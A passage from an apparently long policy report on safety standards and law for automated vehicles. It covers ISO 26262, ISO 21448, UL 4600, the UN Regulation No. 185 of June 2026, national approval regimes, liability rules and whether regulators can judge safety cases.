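Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, checked which of the first edition's techniques for individual pieces of software would work for machine learning. About 40% of the 34 techniques did not apply at all. One is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no meaning for a trained neural network. Others still work, such as fault injection, in which an engineer can break connections in a network and see what happens.

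ISO/PAS 8800 covers much of what was missing. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, designs that limit the effect of failures, testing, and evidence for the safety argument. The perception specialists in Habibullah and colleagues' study struggled with these subjects. But the published version deals with the principles of machine learning, and ISO says it does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. Engineers still have to work out, for example, how precisely to outline a pedestrian in a training picture.

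Test results for such software are also hard to interpret because, as Burton explains, nobody knows exactly how often each kind of input will occur on the road. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pictures of pedestrians, ten of them taken against low sun. The software misses the pedestrian in five of those ten and finds all the others, so it scores 99.5%. On an evening route where one picture in ten has low sun, it would find only 95% of pedestrians. Burton therefore wants evidence about why the software fails as well as how often.

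The standards can also leave a gap between them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to show that perception software can behave dangerously even in a component for which ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. It recommends applying the standards for malfunctions, intended functions and artificial intelligence together.

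ISO is already replacing its specification with a series. It registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), which covers definitions and concepts, as a project on 7 October 2026. Work on a separate report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), began only in June. Engineers have an agreed list of what to consider, but the committee is still working out how to measure it.

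### Other companies' systems, remote staff and updates

The workshop's participants complained that they could no longer tell where a car's safety analysis should stop. The standards partly address this by dividing the causes of harm between them. A table in ISO 21448 assigns security attacks to a separate standard, but places problems caused by roadside equipment and messages between vehicles within the scope of several, including ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. An engineer therefore has to consider a roadside transmitter that sends a wrong message, but may have to follow three or four documents to do so.

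The scope of ISO 21448, published in 2022, also covers remote workers and control rooms when their decisions could lead to a hazard. An engineer using the standard could therefore have looked for problems like the queue of Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut, but would still have had to think of hundreds of cars calling remote workers at once.

The 2022 edition handles updates better. It adds a clause requiring companies to monitor the system on the road once customers start using it, and to check their earlier estimate of risk. This responds to the engineers' worry that a car is approved once but keeps changing.

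### UL 4600 and published safety cases

UL 4600 requires a company to write a safety case, which is an argument, supported by its engineering work, that the vehicle is safe. The standard lists many topics the case must cover, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, and the company must explain why any topic it leaves out does not apply. The standard also calls for an independent assessment and for indicators that show when a claim in the case is false. It does not set a pass mark for a road test or require a particular technology.

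This suits engineers who worried about hidden assumptions. If a taxi depends on a remote worker to clear a junction, the safety case should include that claim, and a critic can ask what happens when the worker is busy. But outsiders can seldom read the whole case. Aurora, an American developer of driverless lorries, has published the framework of its safety case, whose main claims are that the lorry is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Waymo has described its 12 readiness criteria. These publications show how each company organises its argument, but outsiders need the evidence to judge whether it succeeds.

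An independent audit can help, depending on what the auditor examines. In the low-sun example, an auditor could confirm that the engineers logged 3,700 encounters and that the camera never failed, but this would not show that one injury in 100 million miles is the right limit. If the audit covered only the company's procedures, it might not even establish that the encounters were difficult enough.

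The supplier Bosch has described how it argued for the release of one positioning sensor under ISO 21448. Its engineers listed triggering conditions, matched them to tests, and used fault trees and fault injection for rare conditions that other tests did not cover. The account shows that a company can apply the standard to a single component with a limited function. But Bosch sells the sensor, and assuring a whole driving system is a much larger task.

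There is little independent evidence on how the standards work in everyday use. Most studies examine the text of the standards or propose improvements rather than follow engineers through a project. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a seminar that included many engineers from industry. They said that for machine learning, engineers could argue only from test results, because there was no established way to argue from a good development process. They also found that companies treat training data as a trade secret, which makes a model harder for others to assess. ISO published its artificial intelligence specification eight months later, so some of this may have improved.

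### Who writes the standards, and why they come late

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, which send experts to its working groups. Many of these experts work for the companies that will have to follow the standards. According to Hengl in *Safety as a commitment to people*, Moritz Schneider, a functional safety expert at BMW, has chaired the group responsible for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 since late 2025.

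The companies' engineers know the products best, and a standard written without them might be impossible to apply. But they also have an interest in requirements that their own cars can meet. Nothing in the published record shows that this interest is why ISO 21448 lacks firm limits, and good-faith disagreement about what the limits should be would have the same effect. But pedestrians and cyclists, who bear much of the risk, have no comparable group of paid experts to help write the standard.

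Technical standards take years to agree. A committee must first reach consensus on a draft, then at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must approve it, and a final draft must pass another vote with the same threshold (ISO, 2026). Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016, produced a preliminary version in 2019 and ended with publication in June 2022. While the national bodies were voting on the draft in early 2021, Waymo's driverless cars were already carrying passengers around Chandler. The second edition reached only the working-draft stage in July 2026 (ISO, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2026).

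The draft of the new edition of ISO 26262 exempts systems already in development when it comes out. This is fair to companies that designed a car under the old rules, but it means new cars will still follow the 2018 edition for years afterward.

Some of the delay is unavoidable because engineers have to develop good practice before a standard can record it. Salay and colleagues recommended in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning, because the standard assumes that engineers can divide software into stable parts. Tesla has since built its robotaxi service on end-to-end learning. Banning the method might have blocked a useful technology, but the standards committee had no agreed way to assess it, so companies had to devise their own.

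### Topics to argue over or steps to follow?

ISO 26262 lists many techniques in tables and strongly recommends more of them at higher safety grades. UL 4600 mostly names topics, and the company argues that it has dealt with them. ISO 21448 falls between the two, fixing the sequence of activities but leaving a great deal of freedom within each.

Naming topics to address, rather than steps to follow, works better when technology changes quickly. A rule about variable names became useless for neural networks, but a requirement to explain how the company found its software's faults would still have applied. Prescribed steps can also encourage people to stop thinking once they have completed the list. Schneider similarly argues for requiring companies to have a safety management system, which lets authorities insist that companies deal with hazards but leaves the design to them.

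Because of this freedom, two companies could follow ISO 21448 with care, choose limits that differ by a factor of ten, and both claim to comply. Somebody has to judge each company's safety argument, which takes more skill and time than checking whether the company ran a listed test. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, companies do not share a structure for safety cases. A safety case can also be one-sided, as one of Stilgoe's interviewees complained. Prescribed steps at least set a minimum that companies must meet, however clever their arguments are.

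Salay and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the standard would state the purpose of each technique and accept any mature method that achieves it. The rule about variable names, for example, exists to help people understand a program and find its bugs. The proposal works well where a mature alternative exists. But there may be no accepted way to make a large neural network understandable, and the company would then have to admit the gap or argue that it does not matter.

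The choice between a prescribed test and a company's own safety argument can also depend on how much engineers know about a hazard. They understand low sun well enough to prescribe a test, with a dummy on a crossing, a set range of sun heights and a published pass mark. A regulator could compare the results across companies because all their cars would face the same conditions. Nobody can write such a test for a condition they have not thought of. For those conditions, the company has to argue that it searched hard enough for unknown hazards, and the person reviewing the argument needs the knowledge and independence to reject it.

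## What can changes in the law add?

A company can ignore a voluntary standard, and an assessor who finds its safety case unconvincing usually cannot keep its cars off the road. Legislators can change both. They can require approval before sale, impose duties on companies while their cars are in service, make companies report incidents, and decide who pays when a car hurts someone. Governments agreed on the first worldwide rules of this kind in June 2026.

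### What each kind of law can do

Suppose a robotaxi sometimes drives into closed motorway lanes. If the law requires approval before sale, an authority can ask for evidence that the car recognises closures, and refuse approval without it. Duties that apply after launch oblige the company to keep checking the car, including when it changes the software. Incident reports can show the regulator a pattern before anyone is hurt. Liability rules require somebody to compensate a road worker whom the car hits.

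| Legal lever | Part of the assurance gap it could close | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Someone other than the maker has to accept the evidence | Hazards nobody has thought of, and later changes to the car |
| Duties in service | The safety case keeps up with new software, roads and traffic | Problems the company does not measure |
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn of failures that a company might keep quiet | Hazards that have not yet caused a reportable incident |
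| Liability | Makers gain a reason to look for hazards and keep records | Harm that nobody can claim for, such as a blocked street |

European authorities approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that approval requires most of the evidence before sale, in test records and inspections. With self-certification, most of it comes after sale, when the regulator searches companies' reports for signs of trouble.

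### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum held two votes on rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026, because its members belong to two treaties. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, and all that voted supported the rules. These countries recognise each other's approvals, so a maker with approval in one can sell the car in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted for the same requirements under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the 1998 version as a non-binding template that each government can choose to put into national law.

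The binding version, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but according to the official notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object. The regulation then takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object. Blocking it would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

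The rules cover systems at Level 3 and above. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making.

The maker first has to define where and when the system may drive, then submit a safety case for the approval authority to review. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* reports that authorities will use audits, simulation, track tests and driving in real traffic, as well as reviewing documents. They also check whether the maker's list of scenarios covers the conditions it could reasonably foresee, and whether its simulations are credible. These requirements give legal force to the main idea of UL 4600,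 and the maker can no longer let its suppliers assume that somebody else has considered the whole car.

The maker also needs an audited safety management system, which is its set of procedures for assigning responsibility for safety, looking for hazards, training staff and controlling changes. This requirement addresses management failures like Uber's before the death in Tempe. How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor looks for. In July 2026, one working paper on the official guidance proposed dropping the word "effective" from a sentence about a company's communication channels, to streamline the text. Another proposed that the guidance on competence should focus on whether training plans exist and are kept up, but a company can have an excellent training plan and still have a safety driver who watches videos on the job.

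Once the cars are in use, the maker has to monitor them, report significant safety events and store data from the driving system. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that monitoring should give an early warning when a system responds differently from the version that passed its assessment. In October the European Commission presented a test of possible warning signs, using recordings of human driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best sign was the distance to the vehicle ahead. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it would identify the crash about 88% of the time. This is useful for preventing rear-end collisions, but it can't provide a warning when there is no vehicle ahead, such as when a robotaxi is alone in a closed lane.

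CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive data-recording requirements would raise storage costs and create bottlenecks in the supply chain.

Like the draft, the final rules require automated vehicles to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. They do not set a numerical limit on crashes or deaths per mile.

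### What governments postponed

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Governments plan to adopt guidance on interpreting the rules in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. A group that will draft amendments was due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver them. The group's agenda includes several of the engineers' old complaints, according to the working papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

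Changes in the law could address the dependence on remote staff. A British paper from October 2026 proposed first agreeing on definitions that distinguish a worker who advises a car from one who drives it. New requirements might then specify what a car must do when expected help doesn't arrive, as happened to hundreds of robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025. A good safety case would already cover this problem, but a specific requirement would make it harder for a company to overlook.

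The rules for handovers also remain unsettled. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They want the car to give up control gradually, switch off any films it is showing, and bring itself to safety if the person is not ready in time. These changes would make a Level 3 car less dependent on the quick human response that the 2017 workshop distrusted.

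Japan asked for work on end-to-end systems such as Tesla's, noting that it is hard to see how such a system makes decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. It has not yet proposed specific requirements. Manufacturers can apply for approval of these systems in the meantime, since the rules do not favour any technology, but the authority will have to judge them without agreed methods.

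The Netherlands suggested auditing how a company manages its data, training and changes to its models, partly to avoid a new approval for every software update. This would suit a fleet that gets new software every few weeks. But it would rely on the company's own process to catch a bad update, and Waymo, using its own process, approved two corrections that did not work.

The British government also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. Some of these mismatches are probably drafting errors, but until governments correct them, two authorities could reasonably check different things.

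### How national laws compare

| Place | Main rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides before public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426, amended in March 2026 | In force, with a yearly limit except for valet parking | A national approval authority |
| Germany | Autonomous driving law of 2021 | In force | The federal vehicle authority, and a state authority for each operating area |
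| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with its safety principles still in draft in September | The government |
| United States | Federal vehicle safety standards | In force, but none specific to automated driving | The maker |
| California | State permits | In force | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services |
| China | GB 44721-2026 | Published, and applies to new types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 | The government |

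*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) confirms a European Union limit of 1,500 registrations per year for each type of fully automated vehicle. A company with a single model would need three years to build a fleet the size of Waymo's. The regulation also prepares for unlimited registrations in one case, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

The valet parking rules can be specific because the task is simple. The car may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour. Testers place an object behind a curve, on a ramp and in a parking space, and the car must detect it and stop. The object represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect, but the maker specifies that size. Nobody could write a similarly complete list of tests for a taxi in central London. The European Commission therefore supplemented the tests in the wider regulation with the maker's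 own evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

Germany passed a law in 2021, ahead of European rules, that allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. It creates a legal role for remote workers by requiring a technical supervisor, who can switch the system off or authorise a manoeuvre it proposes. If the connection fails, the vehicle must reach a safe state by itself. The German authority, KBA, also grants European small-series approvals, and its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists a certificate for the maker's safety management system among the preconditions.

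The British Act defines safe driving as driving to "an acceptably safe standard", which, as Nolte and colleagues note, allows for some remaining risk. The government must write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. The vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they should make roads safer overall. The imaginary fleet that reduced deaths from 100 to 80 would achieve only the second aim, because careful drivers would have reduced deaths further.

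The draft principles include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the British association for transport technology, called the draft a sensible foundation but asked for clear definitions, objective measures and practical requirements for evidence. Some of the association's members want to sell this technology, so requests for firmer requirements don't come only from the industry's critics.

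The United States has no federal rule on how well an automated system must drive. *Technical Translation Research* (2025) explains how its regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 81 federal safety standards to see how they apply to automated vehicles. As of July 2026, NHTSA had proposed but not adopted changes to the standards for gear controls and brakes. The changes would remove obstacles for cars without ordinary controls, but they include no test of whether a car can recognise a closed lane. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters cover safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders, and the public can comment until July 2027.

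Federal incident reporting currently does more for assurance. Much of what outsiders know about robotaxi crashes comes from it. In 2026, NHTSA asked to collect the reports for three more years, while requiring less of companies and focusing more on safety-critical information. These changes are reasonable if they remove reports of trivial contact between cars, but engineers also learn from events in which nobody was hurt.

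California has more direct power because a company needs state permits to operate driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles used this power when it banned Waymo's cars from freeways, even though they had not hit a road worker. Police have no driver to ticket when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, but a state law that took effect in July 2026 lets them issue a notice to the company instead.

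China is making a formerly recommended standard for automated driving compulsory. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026) describes it as a binding minimum for selling a car there. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that carmakers will have to run simulation, field and road tests and manage safety throughout the product's life. China's delegate to the United Nations said the country had started from the draft global rules and added more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

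One such detail is that if the person in a Level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the standard, it may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This answers the objection that a car parked in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. The United Nations group put off deciding what should follow when a badly chosen stopping place contributes to a collision.

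### From the driver's fault to the maker's product

After an ordinary crash, a court usually considers whether one of the drivers was careless. If nobody was driving, the victim may have to claim against the company that made or operates the system. That can mean a long and expensive dispute about software, so several countries require someone other than the company to pay the victim first.

In Great Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker. Under the 2024 Act, a person who has legitimately handed over the driving does not commit an offence because of how the car drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity becomes responsible for that instead, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false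 information. In Germany, the vehicle's registered keeper is liable even when not at fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the limit for ordinary cars.

These arrangements compensate victims quickly, but they give carmakers a reason to improve their cars only if insurers can recover the money from them. That usually requires showing that the product was defective. The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes this easier. It counts software as a product and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026.

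Suppose a driverless taxi injures a cyclist. The cyclist still has to prove that the taxi was defective and that the defect caused the injury. But if the claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker does not disclose it, the court presumes that the taxi was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the taxi broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. When the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the cyclist may only have to show that a defect was likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

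This changes what a company gains by keeping records. Suppose there are ten such claims of €1 million each, and the software is to blame for five. With full records, the court can tell which five, and the maker pays €5 million. Without records, perhaps only one claim succeeds if the cyclists have to prove everything themselves, and the maker pays €1 million, which is €4 million less than with records. If the court instead presumes a defect whenever the maker cannot produce the evidence, all ten claims succeed and the maker pays €10 million, which is €5 million more than with records.

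A company therefore has a stronger reason to keep its driving data, test results and hazard analyses, which it needs to build a safety case. It may also have a reason to write less candidly. An engineer's note that "the camera struggles at dusk" could help the cyclist in court, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the engineer report the problem by phone. A legal duty to maintain a safety case limits this temptation, since an assessor can ask why nobody examined driving at dusk, but it does not remove it.

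Liability is weakest for hazards that nobody foresaw. The directive lets a maker escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. A maker might use it after an unexpected interaction between several companies' systems, which safety engineers find hardest to predict. The defence would be harder to use after the San Francisco power cut, since a queue for remote help was foreseeable. Even if the defence failed, a resident whose ambulance came late because of stopped robotaxis would have to show that the delay made the injury worse.

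### Can regulators judge a safety case?

A law that requires a safety case achieves little if the authority cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one. The experts whom Ballingall and colleagues interviewed doubted that regulators could build and keep the necessary expertise. An official may have to assess a learned perception system, a simulator and a remote control room, using evidence that the maker selected. People with those skills can usually earn more at a robotaxi company.

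Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals, so a weak authority in one country can affect safety in the others. When Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in the United Nations regulation also applied to authorities that only receive another country's approval, the British delegate replied that they applied only to those that grant one. This saves dozens of countries from repeating the same review, but it also lets a maker look for a lenient authority, and the receiving country may have nobody able to recognize that the review was inadequate. Receiving countries keep some control where they can still decide which services may operate, as London's transport authority can.

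Authorities can get help from technical services, the organisations that test and inspect vehicles for them, but these services face similar difficulties. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a United Nations workshop on using virtual tests for other vehicle regulations had still not settled what qualifications authorities and technical services would need. Makers also usually pay for the tests, so a technical service has a commercial reason to keep them as customers.

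Prior approval can fail even for familiar technology. In 2024 several Japanese car makers admitted irregularities in the tests they had used to get their cars approved. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* reports that Japan responded by adding sample tests of production vehicles from April 2026. This is a sensible remedy for false test results, but it would do less about mistakes in an honest safety case.

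*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which is about advanced AI models, not cars, recommends that decision-makers avoid relying too heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough capacity, and says that reviewing safety cases is one way to build it. A regulator could start with simpler vehicles, such as shuttles on fixed routes, and publish what it learned. The paper also suggests asking a third party for a "risk case", which argues that the system is unsafe. One of the engineers Stilgoe interviewed wanted developers to do much the same. A risk case would save an official from having to find every weakness alone.

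Regulators can be useful even when they know less than the company. An official who cannot check a neural network can still ask what happens when the mobile network fails, or why a second correction should work when the first did not. But the power to refuse approval helps only if regulators are willing to use it against a company that has spent billions on the car.

### When broad wording hides disagreement

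Almost everyone can agree that an automated vehicle should drive as well as a competent and careful human, partly because nobody has defined exactly how well that is. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that traffic laws are sometimes vague and that a driving test checks only a limited number of rules. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes one way to make the standard more exact, in which expert assessors watch people drive and record their opinion of the driving. Draft United Nations guidance requires manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept, but "no single approach is presumed better" (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

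The reaction time assumed for a careful driver can decide whether a crash counts as acceptable. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 13.8 metres, to stop once the brakes are on. One maker assumes that a careful driver reacts in 0.75 seconds. That driver travels 10.4 metres before braking and stops after 24.2 metres, just short of the pedestrian. Another maker assumes 1.5 seconds, so its careful driver needs 34.6 metres and hits the pedestrian. If both makers' cars hit the pedestrian, the first maker has failed its own standard, while the second can call the collision unavoidable.

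Negotiators may not notice how much a definition leaves open until someone applies it to a particular case. An animal advocacy group proposed including animals in the definition of "other road users", and some government experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting.

The European Union's experience suggests that broadly worded rules take years to interpret. Its approval rules date from 2022, but the Commission did not publish its first guide to interpreting them until 2024. An addendum on safety management and remote operation followed in 2025, and then a second on testing and operating domains, according to the Commission's research centre (JRC, 2025).

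Broad wording has advantages, though. A precise limit agreed in 2026 might suit lorries on motorways but not taxis in cities, or become outdated with the next generation of sensors. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the global rules for focusing on performance instead of prescribing designs. Requiring a company to explain its choice of careful driver also allows others to question that choice. In the example, the authority can ask the second maker why it chose 1.5 seconds. The public can do the same only if the maker or the authority publishes the reasoning.

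### Rules that could cost lives

Strict rules can also do harm by keeping safe cars off the road. Waymo's record works out to about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than average human drivers would have had. Suppose a cap keeps 2,500 cars as safe as Waymo's off the road, and each would have driven 60,000 miles a year in place of human drivers. Those 150 million miles would have prevented about 465 injury crashes a year. The European cap could do this kind of harm, and Europe still had no fully driverless passenger service in October 2026.

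The calculation works only for a company that already has Waymo's record. The cap applies equally to newcomers whose cars might be worse than human drivers, and nobody can use crash figures to tell them from safer companies in advance. European roads may also have fewer crashes to prevent. The law is not the only reason Europe lacks services, since the largest American companies chose to start at home.

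A cap does not have to prevent learning. A company that used its full allowance of 1,500 cars would drive about 90 million miles a year at the same rate of use. Human drivers in Waymo's areas would have about 340 injury crashes over that distance, so a system twice as dangerous would be obvious within months, before it could spread to tens of thousands of cars. Another flaw in the European limit is that it does not rise when the results are good. Regulators could raise each fleet's allowance in steps when the crash record, the monitoring data and the safety case all support it, and lower it when a correction fails.
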